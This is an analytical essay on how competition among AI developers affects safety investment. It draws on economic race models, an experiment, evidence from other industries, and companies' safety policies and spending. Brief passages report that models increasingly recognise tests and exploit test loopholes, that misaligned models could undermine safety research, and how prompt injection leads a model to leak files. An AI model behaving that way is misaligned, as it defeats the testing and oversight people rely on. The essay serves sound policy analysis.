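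In Polborn's model, each developer chooses how far to loosen its restrictions. Looser restrictions make its technology stronger, but beyond some unknown limit the technology destroys everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses, so cautious developers gain nothing by staying behind, and they all match the most reckless one.

An additional rival has two main effects. Because the winner has to beat more developers, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide who wins, so there is less to gain from recklessness. The personal cost of a catastrophe hardly changes, however, since "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". If *w* is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how much strength decides the contest, the probability of catastrophe in Polborn's example is

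P = 1 / [1 + N²(1 + w/N) / ((N − 1)αw)]

The table compares this probability, with w = 0.1 and α = 30, to two versions of Gan's racing hurdle. In one, the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. In the other, each developer has its own fixed hazard.

| Developers | Gan: hurdle, fixed industry hazard | Gan: hurdle, fixed hazard per developer | Polborn: probability of catastrophe |
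|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 42% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 39% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% | 35% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% | 32% |

When hazard is set per developer, each developer hurries slightly less with four rivals than with two. But the industry still becomes more dangerous as it grows from one developer to five, because each extra developer adds its own hazard.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about where catastrophes come from. If the danger is a hidden property of the technology, as it was with the atmosphere, another equally careful developer doesn't add to it. If each developer can have a separate accident, the number of developers matters a great deal. With an independent 5 percent chance of disaster at each company, the total risk is about 10 percent for two companies and 19 percent for four. AI probably has both kinds of danger. A flaw in a training method that everyone uses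 is a shared danger, while a stolen model or a botched safety test is a separate accident.

Polborn's result also has conditions. It holds for the safest outcome the rivals could settle on, but they could always settle on total recklessness instead, because no developer gains by being the only careful one. It also requires that the value of winning not exceed the loss from a catastrophe, which seems reasonable for extinction but less so for a survivable disaster. Polborn later co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, in which splitting resources among more firms raises the risk, so the results of Polborn's own models conflict.

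The models agree more closely about the effect of the size of the reward for being ahead. If α falls from 30 to 3, the probability of catastrophe with two developers drops from 42 to 7 percent, a much bigger change than adding rivals makes. This is consistent with the large effects of enmity in *Racing to the Precipice* and of prize-sharing in Tan's model.

### A race in the laboratory

The models assume that developers calculate correctly, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants play competing technology companies. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment.

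Participants played in pairs. In each round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one. A player who chose Safe earned 1 point against a Safe opponent and 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending with each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

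A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a game of average length, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 points each if the maximum was 10 percent, but only 7 if it was 90 percent. Participants often chose Unsafe even when the maximum was 90 percent.

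The results didn't support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their willingness to gamble in a separate test didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponent's choices. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002).

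The evidence for the effect in the title is much weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. The reduction was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After rounds in which both had chosen Unsafe, players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe, based on the sum of the published coefficients.

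Any effect of falling behind could also be due to the rules. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, so players who expected to lose had little reason not to choose Unsafe, which earned more points each round. In a race where a catastrophe hurts everyone, the loser would be at risk too, so the experiment can't test Tan's argument. Every race also had two players, so the results can't show how the number of racers affects safety. They do provide some evidence that one developer's carelessness encourages another's.

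### How well the models fit AI developers

Most of these race models give a single winner much or all of the reward. The frontier AI market hasn't worked that way so far, since several developers earn billions of dollars at once and customers can switch to a better AI model a few months later. If that continues, being first is worth less than it is in the race models, and a developer loses less by spending an extra month on testing. But developers act on what they expect, and one that counts on Korinek and Vipra's intelligence feedback loop, as Anthropic seems to, will race as though there were a single prize.

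The assumption that safety slows a developer down fits release precautions best. It doesn't fit safety work that improves the product, which would raise a team's score in the *Racing to the Precipice* model rather than lower it.

The models only partly cover long-horizon safety research. Tan and Gan both assume that safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower race gives researchers longer to work. Neither model has a developer decide whether to fund a ten-year project whose results its rivals will share. The models are therefore more informative about how much time slow research gets than about who funds it. They also leave out adverse findings altogether, since no developer can discover a danger and hide it.

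The models also leave out customers who prefer a safer product. This omission matters when the harm falls on customers, because competition for them can then raise safety spending, as in Tsoy's model. It matters much less for catastrophic risk, because a slightly lower chance of disaster benefits everyone, and the customer who pays extra for a safer model gets almost none of that benefit.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the belief that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that people overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, some developers are racing by mistake, and better information about the gains from winning could slow them down without any change in market structure. A company whose share price depends on the size of those gains would be harder to persuade.

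Gan models a domestic industry and acknowledges leaving out foreign rivals, the omission that most weakens the case for concentration. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as one between the United States and China. If that is the race that matters, an American monopolist would still have a Chinese rival.

Suppose three American developers and one Chinese developer compete on equal terms, and the three American ones merge, reducing the number of racers from four to two. In Gan's model, this cuts the hurdle from 10.6 to 5.0 percent a month, which is still 20 times the hurdle for a developer with no rivals. In Tan's model, the merger changes nothing, because the company still fears that someone else will deploy first. In Polborn's example, the merger raises the probability of catastrophe from 35 to 42 percent.

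## What other industries show about competition and safety

Nobody can yet test the race models against a record of AI disasters, but economists have used the long records of failures and accidents at banks, airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals to check whether firms take less care when competition increases. The answer varies with what a careless firm stands to lose, whether regulators inspect it, what its customers can see, and whether it competes on price.

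### What a bank has to lose

Banking is the closest match to the claim about secure developers. A bank's charter, or license to operate, is worth the future profits the bank would lose if it failed. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether growing competition had made American bank charters less valuable, and whether banks responded by taking more risk and holding less capital.

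Suppose a bank can earn a guaranteed $5 million on safe loans, or make risky loans that have an 80 percent chance of earning $12 million and otherwise cause the bank to fail. Deposit insurance repays the depositors if the bank fails, and it used to cost a bank the same however risky its loans were. Looking only at this year, the owners prefer the risky loans, which are worth $9.6 million to them on average. But if the bank fails, they also lose its charter. If the charter is worth $30 million, the safe loans leave them with $35 million and the risky ones with $33.6 million on average, so they choose the safe loans. If new competitors cut the charter's value to $15 million, the figures become $20 million and $21.6 million, so they choose the risky loans. The owners do better on average with the risky loans whenever the charter is worth less than $23 million.

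Keeley compared the market value of large banks with their book value and found that banks with more valuable charters held more capital and paid less to borrow from uninsured lenders. The main doubt is about causation, since investors can also value a bank highly because its loans are good.

*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) calls the evidence on banks "mixed" and describes how market power can increase risk rather than reduce it. Banks with market power charge higher interest rates on loans, which can push borrowers into riskier projects.

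For example, suppose a business borrows $100. One project returns $120 for certain. Another returns $121 nine times in ten and otherwise $90, all of which goes to the bank. At 6 percent interest, the safe project leaves the owner $14 and the risky one $13.50 on average. At 15 percent, the figures are $5 and $5.40, so the owner chooses the risky project. A bank without competitors might still charge 15 percent, because it would collect $112.50 on average, and it can't collect more than about $111 without making the risky project more attractive. *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) tested this view on about 2,500 American banks and 2,600 banks in 134 less industrialized countries, and found that banks facing more competition were less likely to fail.

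In 2010 David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two effects. Lower interest rates make each borrower less likely to default, but they also reduce the income from repaid loans that banks use to cover their losses. If a bank loses $50 on each default and earns $6 on each repaid loan, it breaks even when about 11 percent of its borrowers default. If it earns only $2, it breaks even at about 4 percent. In their model, adding banks to a very concentrated market makes each bank safer, but beyond some number the loss of income outweighs the drop in defaults, and further competition makes banks riskier.

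In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, thinner margins bring a bank closer to failure. The bank may respond by making safer loans, but these reduce the risk of failure by less than the thinner margins increase it. An AI developer under competitive pressure might likewise test its models more carefully and still go bankrupt before a ten-year research program produces anything.

### Airline profits and accidents

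Airlines can save money by putting off maintenance or training. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins a year earlier, controlling for factors such as the length of their flights. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

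That estimate is borderline statistically significant. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it unlikely that profits and safety are linked only because good managers produce both.

The link held mainly for the smaller airlines in the sample. For them, the same increase in margin went with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents, while Rose found no clear effect for the largest airlines. There were too few accidents to be sure of this difference, but it was clear in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration may supervise the largest airlines more closely, which would leave them less room to cut back on safety in a bad year. The largest airlines may also find it easier to borrow.

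Low profits aren't the same as competition, and Rose warns that the results aren't evidence for or against the 1978 deregulation of American airlines. The accident data show no increase in risk after deregulation. *Airline Safety Debate*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation, reports that fatal accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year before deregulation to 3.8 after it. Flying had been getting safer for decades as the technology improved, so competition may not have caused any of the decline, but it did no obvious harm.

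Poorer airlines may not always be more dangerous. According to Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015), Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied large American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most common when an airline was close to its profit target and less common when it was well above or below it.

### Inspectors and the cost of a shutdown

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. Regulators kept setting electricity prices for the rest, which gave economists a comparison group. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved at the reactors that were sold, with fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers.

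The likely reason is that an accident stops production. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour, a month's shutdown costs its owner $14.4 million in addition to the repairs. A utility whose approved prices cover its costs has less to lose. Other economists found that the reactors sold to competing companies also produced considerably more electricity, so safety and output seem to have both depended on good maintenance.

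The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns with corrected data and methods and found a much weaker effect, with no significant effect when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms, but the safer conclusion is that competition did no measurable harm. Competition also doesn't guarantee good management. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that American reactors ran much more reliably than those in other rich countries, including some that had opened their electricity markets earlier.

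Hausman stresses that this mechanism needs a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep a faulty reactor running, especially if it is due to close soon and has few future profits to protect. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) provides some further evidence that regulators matter. It compares reactors by how long officials reviewed them before granting an operating license. Reactors with 10 percent longer reviews had about 4 percent fewer reportable safety events a month. This is only a correlation, although it holds under many statistical controls.

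### What customers can see, and what they want

In 2006 the English National Health Service began offering patients a choice of five hospitals and publishing more information about quality. It also began paying hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so a hospital could no longer win patients by being cheaper. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, compared changes in death rates at 160 hospitals between 2003 and 2007. They estimated that a 10 percent higher Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, raised the death rate from heart attacks by 2.46 percent. For the average hospital in the study, that is about one more death a year. They also found that competition didn't raise spending.

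Before the reform, the pattern was the opposite, with more heart attack deaths where hospitals had more competitors. At that time, local health agencies bargained with hospitals over price and waiting times, and there was little information about the quality of treatment, so a hospital could gain by cutting costs in ways buyers wouldn't notice. After the reform, hospitals with lower death rates saw larger increases in patients, which suggests that patients or their doctors were choosing partly on quality.

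The main reason for doubt is that heart attack patients arrive as emergencies and seldom choose their hospital. Competition could have improved their care only if competing for planned operations improved how the whole hospital was run. The American evidence is also divided. Gaynor and colleagues report that most studies of Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, found that competition under fixed prices improved care, but one study of the Los Angeles area found more deaths in less concentrated markets.

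Fixed prices had a much worse effect on vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Private garages do the tests at a price set by the state, and most drivers want to pass. A garage that fails a car may lose the owner's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars fail, so one more competitor led a station to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

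Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from pass rates, after allowing for each car's model, age and mileage, rather than observing it directly. Other patterns support the inference. Competition had more effect on cars whose results were easier to manipulate, and little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. New stations were the most lenient. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when other stations were nearby.

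In 2010 New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 station audits, some of them undercover, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. This evidently didn't end the leniency, perhaps because an auditor who visits once or twice a year sees very few of a station's tests.

Prices were fixed at both hospitals and emissions stations, but competition improved treatment at the hospitals and led the stations to pass cars that should have failed. When firms can't compete on price, they compete on whatever else their customers notice and want. Patients want treatment that helps them survive, but drivers want a passing certificate even if their car's exhaust harms other people.

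| Industry | What customers can judge | Prices | Inspection | What carelessness can cost the firm | Effect of competition on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Little, and insured depositors needn't look | Mostly free | Capital rules | The charter | Disputed |
| Airlines | Some of it | Free since 1978 | Strong, especially for large airlines | Passengers and insurance costs | No visible harm |
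| Nuclear plants | Nothing, since all electricity is alike | Free | Strong | Income during a shutdown | None, or slightly good |
| English hospitals before 2006 | Waiting times | Negotiated | National standards | Little | Probably bad |
| English hospitals after 2006 | More about quality | Fixed | National standards | Patients | Good |
| Emissions stations | Whether the car passes | Fixed | Occasional audits | The license, if caught | Bad |

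### The four kinds of AI safety work

Safety work that improves the product most resembles hospital care after 2006. A business that uses a model every day can see many of its mistakes and switch to a more reliable one, so competition should help. But AI prices aren't fixed as hospital prices were, and a developer could save money by not fixing faults that buyers are slow to notice. Some customers also want things that make a model less safe, such as fewer refusals, much as some drivers want an easy test.

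Release precautions depend heavily on inspection. Where a regulator can take an unsafe model off the market, a careless developer loses revenue, as a careless reactor owner does. Rose's results suggest that without close supervision, a developer's finances matter more, and a struggling developer is more likely to cut its testing. This gives some support to the claim that secure profits favor safety, but the same results suggest that closer supervision could have the same effect.

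The emissions study is relevant to outside testing of AI models. If developers can choose which company tests their models, competition among testing companies could make those companies lenient, even if there were only one developer. Bennett and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance, where companies' bond ratings rose after a third rating agency began competing.

Charter value applies to AI with an important change. Anthropic's value lies mostly in the profits that investors expect later, so it has a great deal to lose. A bank protects its charter by making safe loans. A developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose its future profits to a rival instead. Let *V* be the value of those profits, *f* the extra chance that a hasty release destroys them, and *d* the chance that a delay does. If the hasty release also brings an immediate gain of *G*, the developer should delay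 only when

(f − d)V > G

Suppose *V* is $900 billion, *f* is 2 percent, *d* is 1 percent and *G* is $5 billion. The left side is $9 billion, so the developer delays. If *V* falls to $300 billion, the left side is $3 billion and the developer releases the model, as Keeley's argument predicts. But if *d* is 3 percent, the developer releases the model however large *V* is, and a larger *V* gives it a stronger reason to hurry. Larger future profits therefore make a developer more careful only if an accident threatens those profits more than a rival does.

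None of these studies measured anything like long-horizon safety research. A valuable charter gives a firm a reason to want to be around in ten years, but Keeley's banks protected themselves by holding capital, which helps the bank that holds it, and not by funding research that would have made every bank safer.

Vehicle emissions testing provides a little evidence on how competition affects adverse findings. Competition made stations less willing to give customers the bad news that their vehicles had failed. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles had a pass rate about 4 percentage points lower than other stations, other things equal. This may be because they had no customers to please, although fleet vehicles may also get harder use. The result is weak support for in-house safety teams, since most of these organizations were public bodies and utilities that could repair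 a failed vehicle privately and put it back on the road, whereas a developer whose model fails a test may have to delay a product.

Rose found that among the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with *more* reported incidents. Either profitable large airlines had more close calls, or they were more willing to report them. Counts of problems disclosed by AI developers would be ambiguous in the same way, because the developer that discloses the most problems may simply be the most honest.

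### Where the comparison breaks

Most of these studies don't measure market concentration. Rose measured profits, and Hausman measured a change in ownership and price regulation. The hospital and emissions studies do measure competition, but among local businesses. A frontier developer sells the same model worldwide, so its bad decisions can affect far more people than a lenient garage's can.

The accidents in these studies were also common enough to count. Even so, the average airline in Rose's sample had a fatal accident only about once in six years, which made it hard to estimate what caused them. Catastrophes are much harder to study because they are rarer. If a reactor has a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster each year, 100 reactors operating for ten years would be expected to have 0.1 disasters. If competition doubled the risk, the expected number would rise to 0.2, and in most decades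 nobody would see any difference. Hausman had to assume that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a catastrophe. This may be reasonable for reactors, which engineers understand well, but it is much less so for AI, because a model could make fewer everyday mistakes and still be capable of helping with a biological weapon.

The most important difference is that the firms in these studies already knew how to reduce their risks. An airline that wants fewer accidents can replace worn parts sooner and train its pilots for longer, and a bank can hold more capital. An inspector can check whether they have done so. The only question was whether firms would pay for these precautions. Some release precautions for AI are similar, such as testing a model for a known weakness before selling it.

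Long-horizon safety research exists because nobody yet has reliable methods for dealing with some of the dangers of AI. Rose's results suggest that airlines with more money have fewer accidents because they can buy more maintenance. An AI developer with more money can hire more researchers, but they may spend ten years on an idea that fails, and no inspector can require them to succeed. Ordering developers to use the best available method wouldn't help much either if that method didn't work.

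## What AI companies spend on safety and why

AI companies seldom publish what they spend on safety. A company listed in the United States has to report its total research expense, but accounting rules don't require it to say how much went to safety, and developers have no common definition of safety work. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. Comparing companies' safety spending directly would still require budgets that they keep private, so the evidence for 2025 and 2026 consists of proxies.

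### Compute, papers and staff

The figure closest to a safety budget comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research its models do, how well it oversees AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

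The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If that week was typical and all the compute had gone to research, safety would have received about $600 million of this. The true amount must be lower, because much of the compute serves customers.

A share of compute measured over one week can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose a safety team uses 6 units of compute a week and capability researchers use 94. If a large training run ends and capability research drops to 69 units, safety's share rises from 6 to 8 percent, although the safety team is doing no more than before. Safety research also needs things other than compute. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, relays Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the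 share doesn't measure total effort.

Safety's share is higher in published papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classified 255 of 1,272 company papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or 20 percent, as work on safety and reliability. The academic share was 14 percent (438 of 3,140). The company figure can't be read as a share of research spending, because safety is probably overrepresented in what companies publish. They have strong commercial reasons to keep capability methods secret and weaker ones to keep safety methods secret.

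The corporate safety papers were concentrated in testing and in alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developer intends. Companies published little on what goes wrong after release and hardly anything on the safety of AI agents, even though they were already selling agents. Testing and alignment both help to make a product work, so the pattern roughly fits the idea that companies favor research whose returns they can capture (appropriability). The count combines all the companies, so it can't be used to rank Google against Anthropic.

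Staff counts are older and less complete. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that, by his estimate, the number of people there working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That month, Google DeepMind's main team for this work reported that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent in 2024 up to that point, but it didn't give a starting number.

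Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure, because AI models now do some of the work. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week, and only the 50 or so most urgent go to a person. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned investors that its models increasingly perform its safety research too, and that misaligned models could undermine that research. A developer could therefore get much more safety research from the same staff but have less reason to trust it.

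### Google and Meta against Anthropic and OpenAI

Google and Meta have had secure advertising profits throughout the race to build frontier models, while Anthropic and OpenAI have depended on investors. If secure profits drove safety work, Google and Meta should be ahead in it.

Two nonprofits have graded all four companies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded each company on 35 indicators, including its testing, safety research and plans for controlling more capable systems. SaferAI, a French organization, rates how well companies identify and manage the risks of their models.

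| Developer | Main source of money | *AI Safety Index*, December 2025 (an A is 4) | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors | 2.67 | 35% |
| OpenAI | Investors | 2.31 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Advertising | 2.08 | 20% |
| Meta | Advertising | 1.10 | 22% |
| xAI | Investors | 1.17 | 18% |

The two investor-funded companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, score higher on both scales than Google DeepMind and Meta. They average 2.49 on the *AI Safety Index*, compared with 1.59 for the other two. This counts against the strong claim that only a developer with secure profits can afford safety work.

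This comparison doesn't show that insecurity makes developers careful, though. xAI also depended on investors, and adding it to the first group lowers that group's average to 2.05, slightly below Google DeepMind's score. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta, both funded by advertising, is larger than the gap between the two pairs. With so few companies, one unusual developer can produce almost any pattern.

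The grades are also biased, because they depend heavily on what companies disclose. A developer that published a detailed policy and did little else could outscore one that had a large safety team but disclosed little. The grades are least informative about long-horizon safety research. In the July 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, no company scored above a D for its plans to control much more capable systems, so the leaders were ahead mainly on testing, disclosure and internal policy.

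Google and Meta have mixed records on safety and long-term research despite their secure profits. Google DeepMind has supported research on the dangers of advanced AI for about a decade, including a good deal of interpretability work, as one would expect if secure profits encouraged such research. But in March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the safety documentation it had promised for major new models. It described the release as experimental and published a short version of the documentation weeks later. Google evidently hurried despite its advertising revenue. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, its laboratory for long-term research, but spared the new team that builds its frontier models. FAIR did the kind of slow research that secure profits supposedly protect, though it wasn't a safety laboratory.

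### What else separates the companies

Founders' aims fit the ranking at least as well as finances do. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with safety in its stated mission. DeepMind's founders were worried about advanced AI before Google bought their company in 2014. Meta built its laboratory around Yann LeCun, who thought such worries were greatly exaggerated. Founders' aims don't explain xAI's position, since Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before founding it.

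Trout expects founders of young, venture-backed AI companies to be overconfident and optimistic, and so to do too little about catastrophic risks. If this is right, Anthropic and OpenAI lead on safety despite being start-ups.

Staff also choose companies that suit them. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within weeks. A move like that increases safety research at one company and reduces it at the other, possibly without increasing the total. Comparing companies can therefore overstate how much a company's culture or finances affect the total amount of safety work.

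Corporate form is another possible explanation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the public benefit. Axios suggests that some investors could discount the stock for this reason, which would raise Anthropic's cost of capital. This would be a cost of its mission that doesn't appear in any safety budget.

It is unclear how much these arrangements matter in practice. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust that elects most of its board, and he thinks the trust seems designed more for good governance than for AI safety. xAI was a public benefit corporation until 2024, and OpenAI became one in October 2025, well after it had earned most of its reputation, good and bad, for safety work.

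### Promises that rivals put under strain

In July 2023, when Vipra and Korinek considered OpenAI the clear leader, the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the new team. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had taken second place to products.

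The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the compute OpenAI had already secured, not what it bought later. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. If capacity grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been 6.7 percent of the total a year later and less than 1 percent by July 2026, even if OpenAI had kept its promise.

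OpenAI didn't blame competitors for what happened, and ChatGPT's popularity was also using up its chips. The episode is therefore fair evidence that products can crowd out slow safety research, but weaker evidence that rivals were the cause. A secure monopolist with as many customers might have faced the same chip shortage.

In Gan's model of how a developer divides its compute, committing a fixed share to safety research before anyone knows how well it works has little downside, unless the research also advances capability. Taking extra safety compute from customers, most of it early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in the main example, almost as much as the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. But a developer that gave customers slower or scarcer service to fund safety would give rivals a chance to take them. The model leaves out this competition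 because it includes only a single developer and a regulator.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision about other developers to the *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's, to avoid what the framework calls "a race to the bottom."

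Whether the clause is reasonable depends on where catastrophes come from. In Polborn's model, the danger depends only on the least cautious developer, so the others can relax to that developer's level without adding to it. But suppose each company can cause its own disaster. If the yearly chance is 5 percent at one careless developer and 1 percent at each of two careful ones, the total risk is about 7 percent. If the two careful developers relax until their own chance is 4 percent each, they are still safer than the careless one, but the total rises to about 12 percent. The condition about overall risk should then stop OpenAI from using the clause, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met, at a time when it was losing customers.

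Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has moved in the same direction. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. The October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, but required it in that case to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act.

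Version 3, in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." The company also gave reasons unrelated to competitors, including that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold.

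This is the clearest case of a developer citing competition as a reason to weaken a safety commitment. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, which casts doubt on the idea that more money would have prevented the change. A company with plenty of cash can still fear falling behind. The stated reason may also be an excuse, since a company that simply wanted more revenue could blame its rivals.

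Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that by August 2026 the company had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A changed threshold may be stricter or looser, so these revisions were not necessarily a retreat. The report also lists ways in which its main conclusions could be wrong, including that Anthropic's models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic therefore disclosed at least some adverse findings when it was about to sell shares.

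Google DeepMind has similar worries about acting alone, and warned in the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless other developers adopt them too. A company with secure profits can evidently reason about rivals much as a start-up does.

Competition may have changed release precautions faster than it changed written policies. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had to test new models from months to days, and its sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts could be true. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and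 exploit loopholes in the tests. The same amount of testing time would therefore provide less assurance than it used to.

The one hint about how competition affects the division of compute comes from Anthropic. When it published its measurements, including the 6 percent figure, it wrote that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on their pace. Anthropic therefore seems to think its current numbers depend partly on what its rivals do, though it didn't say which numbers would move or by how much.

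### Safeguards that spread between rivals

Competition has also spread safety practices. OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* three months after Anthropic published its policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Anthropic had said it hoped rivals would copy its policy, and its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists making AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law" among the company's aims.

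Governments deserve some of the credit for these frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish one, so several of the later frameworks were responses to that shared promise and not only to a rival's example. Publishing a framework also costs little, so it is much weaker evidence than a safeguard that costs money each time a customer uses the model.

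AI companies have accepted the costs of guarding against biological weapons despite fierce competition and without a law that required them to. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters meant to block help with these weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models that year after testing couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. An early prototype of Anthropic's filters raised the compute needed to answer users by 23.7 percent. Fear of a scandal or later regulation may have been enough to make companies accept such costs, and one company's decision made it harder for the next to explain why it had done less.

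Developers may copy disclosure as well. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic published the methods behind its three measurements so that other frontier developers could use them. Anthropic also considers compute one of the easiest parts of AI research to verify. If Google and OpenAI released a safety share using the same definition, platform-funded and investor-funded developers could be compared without relying on grades.

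### Safety as a selling point

Customers pay for some safety work, and developers compete on it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it advertised the model as harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, which can lead it to send private files to a stranger. A bank that lets an agent read its email would want a model that resists such attacks. Competition should therefore increase spending on this and other safety work that improves the product.

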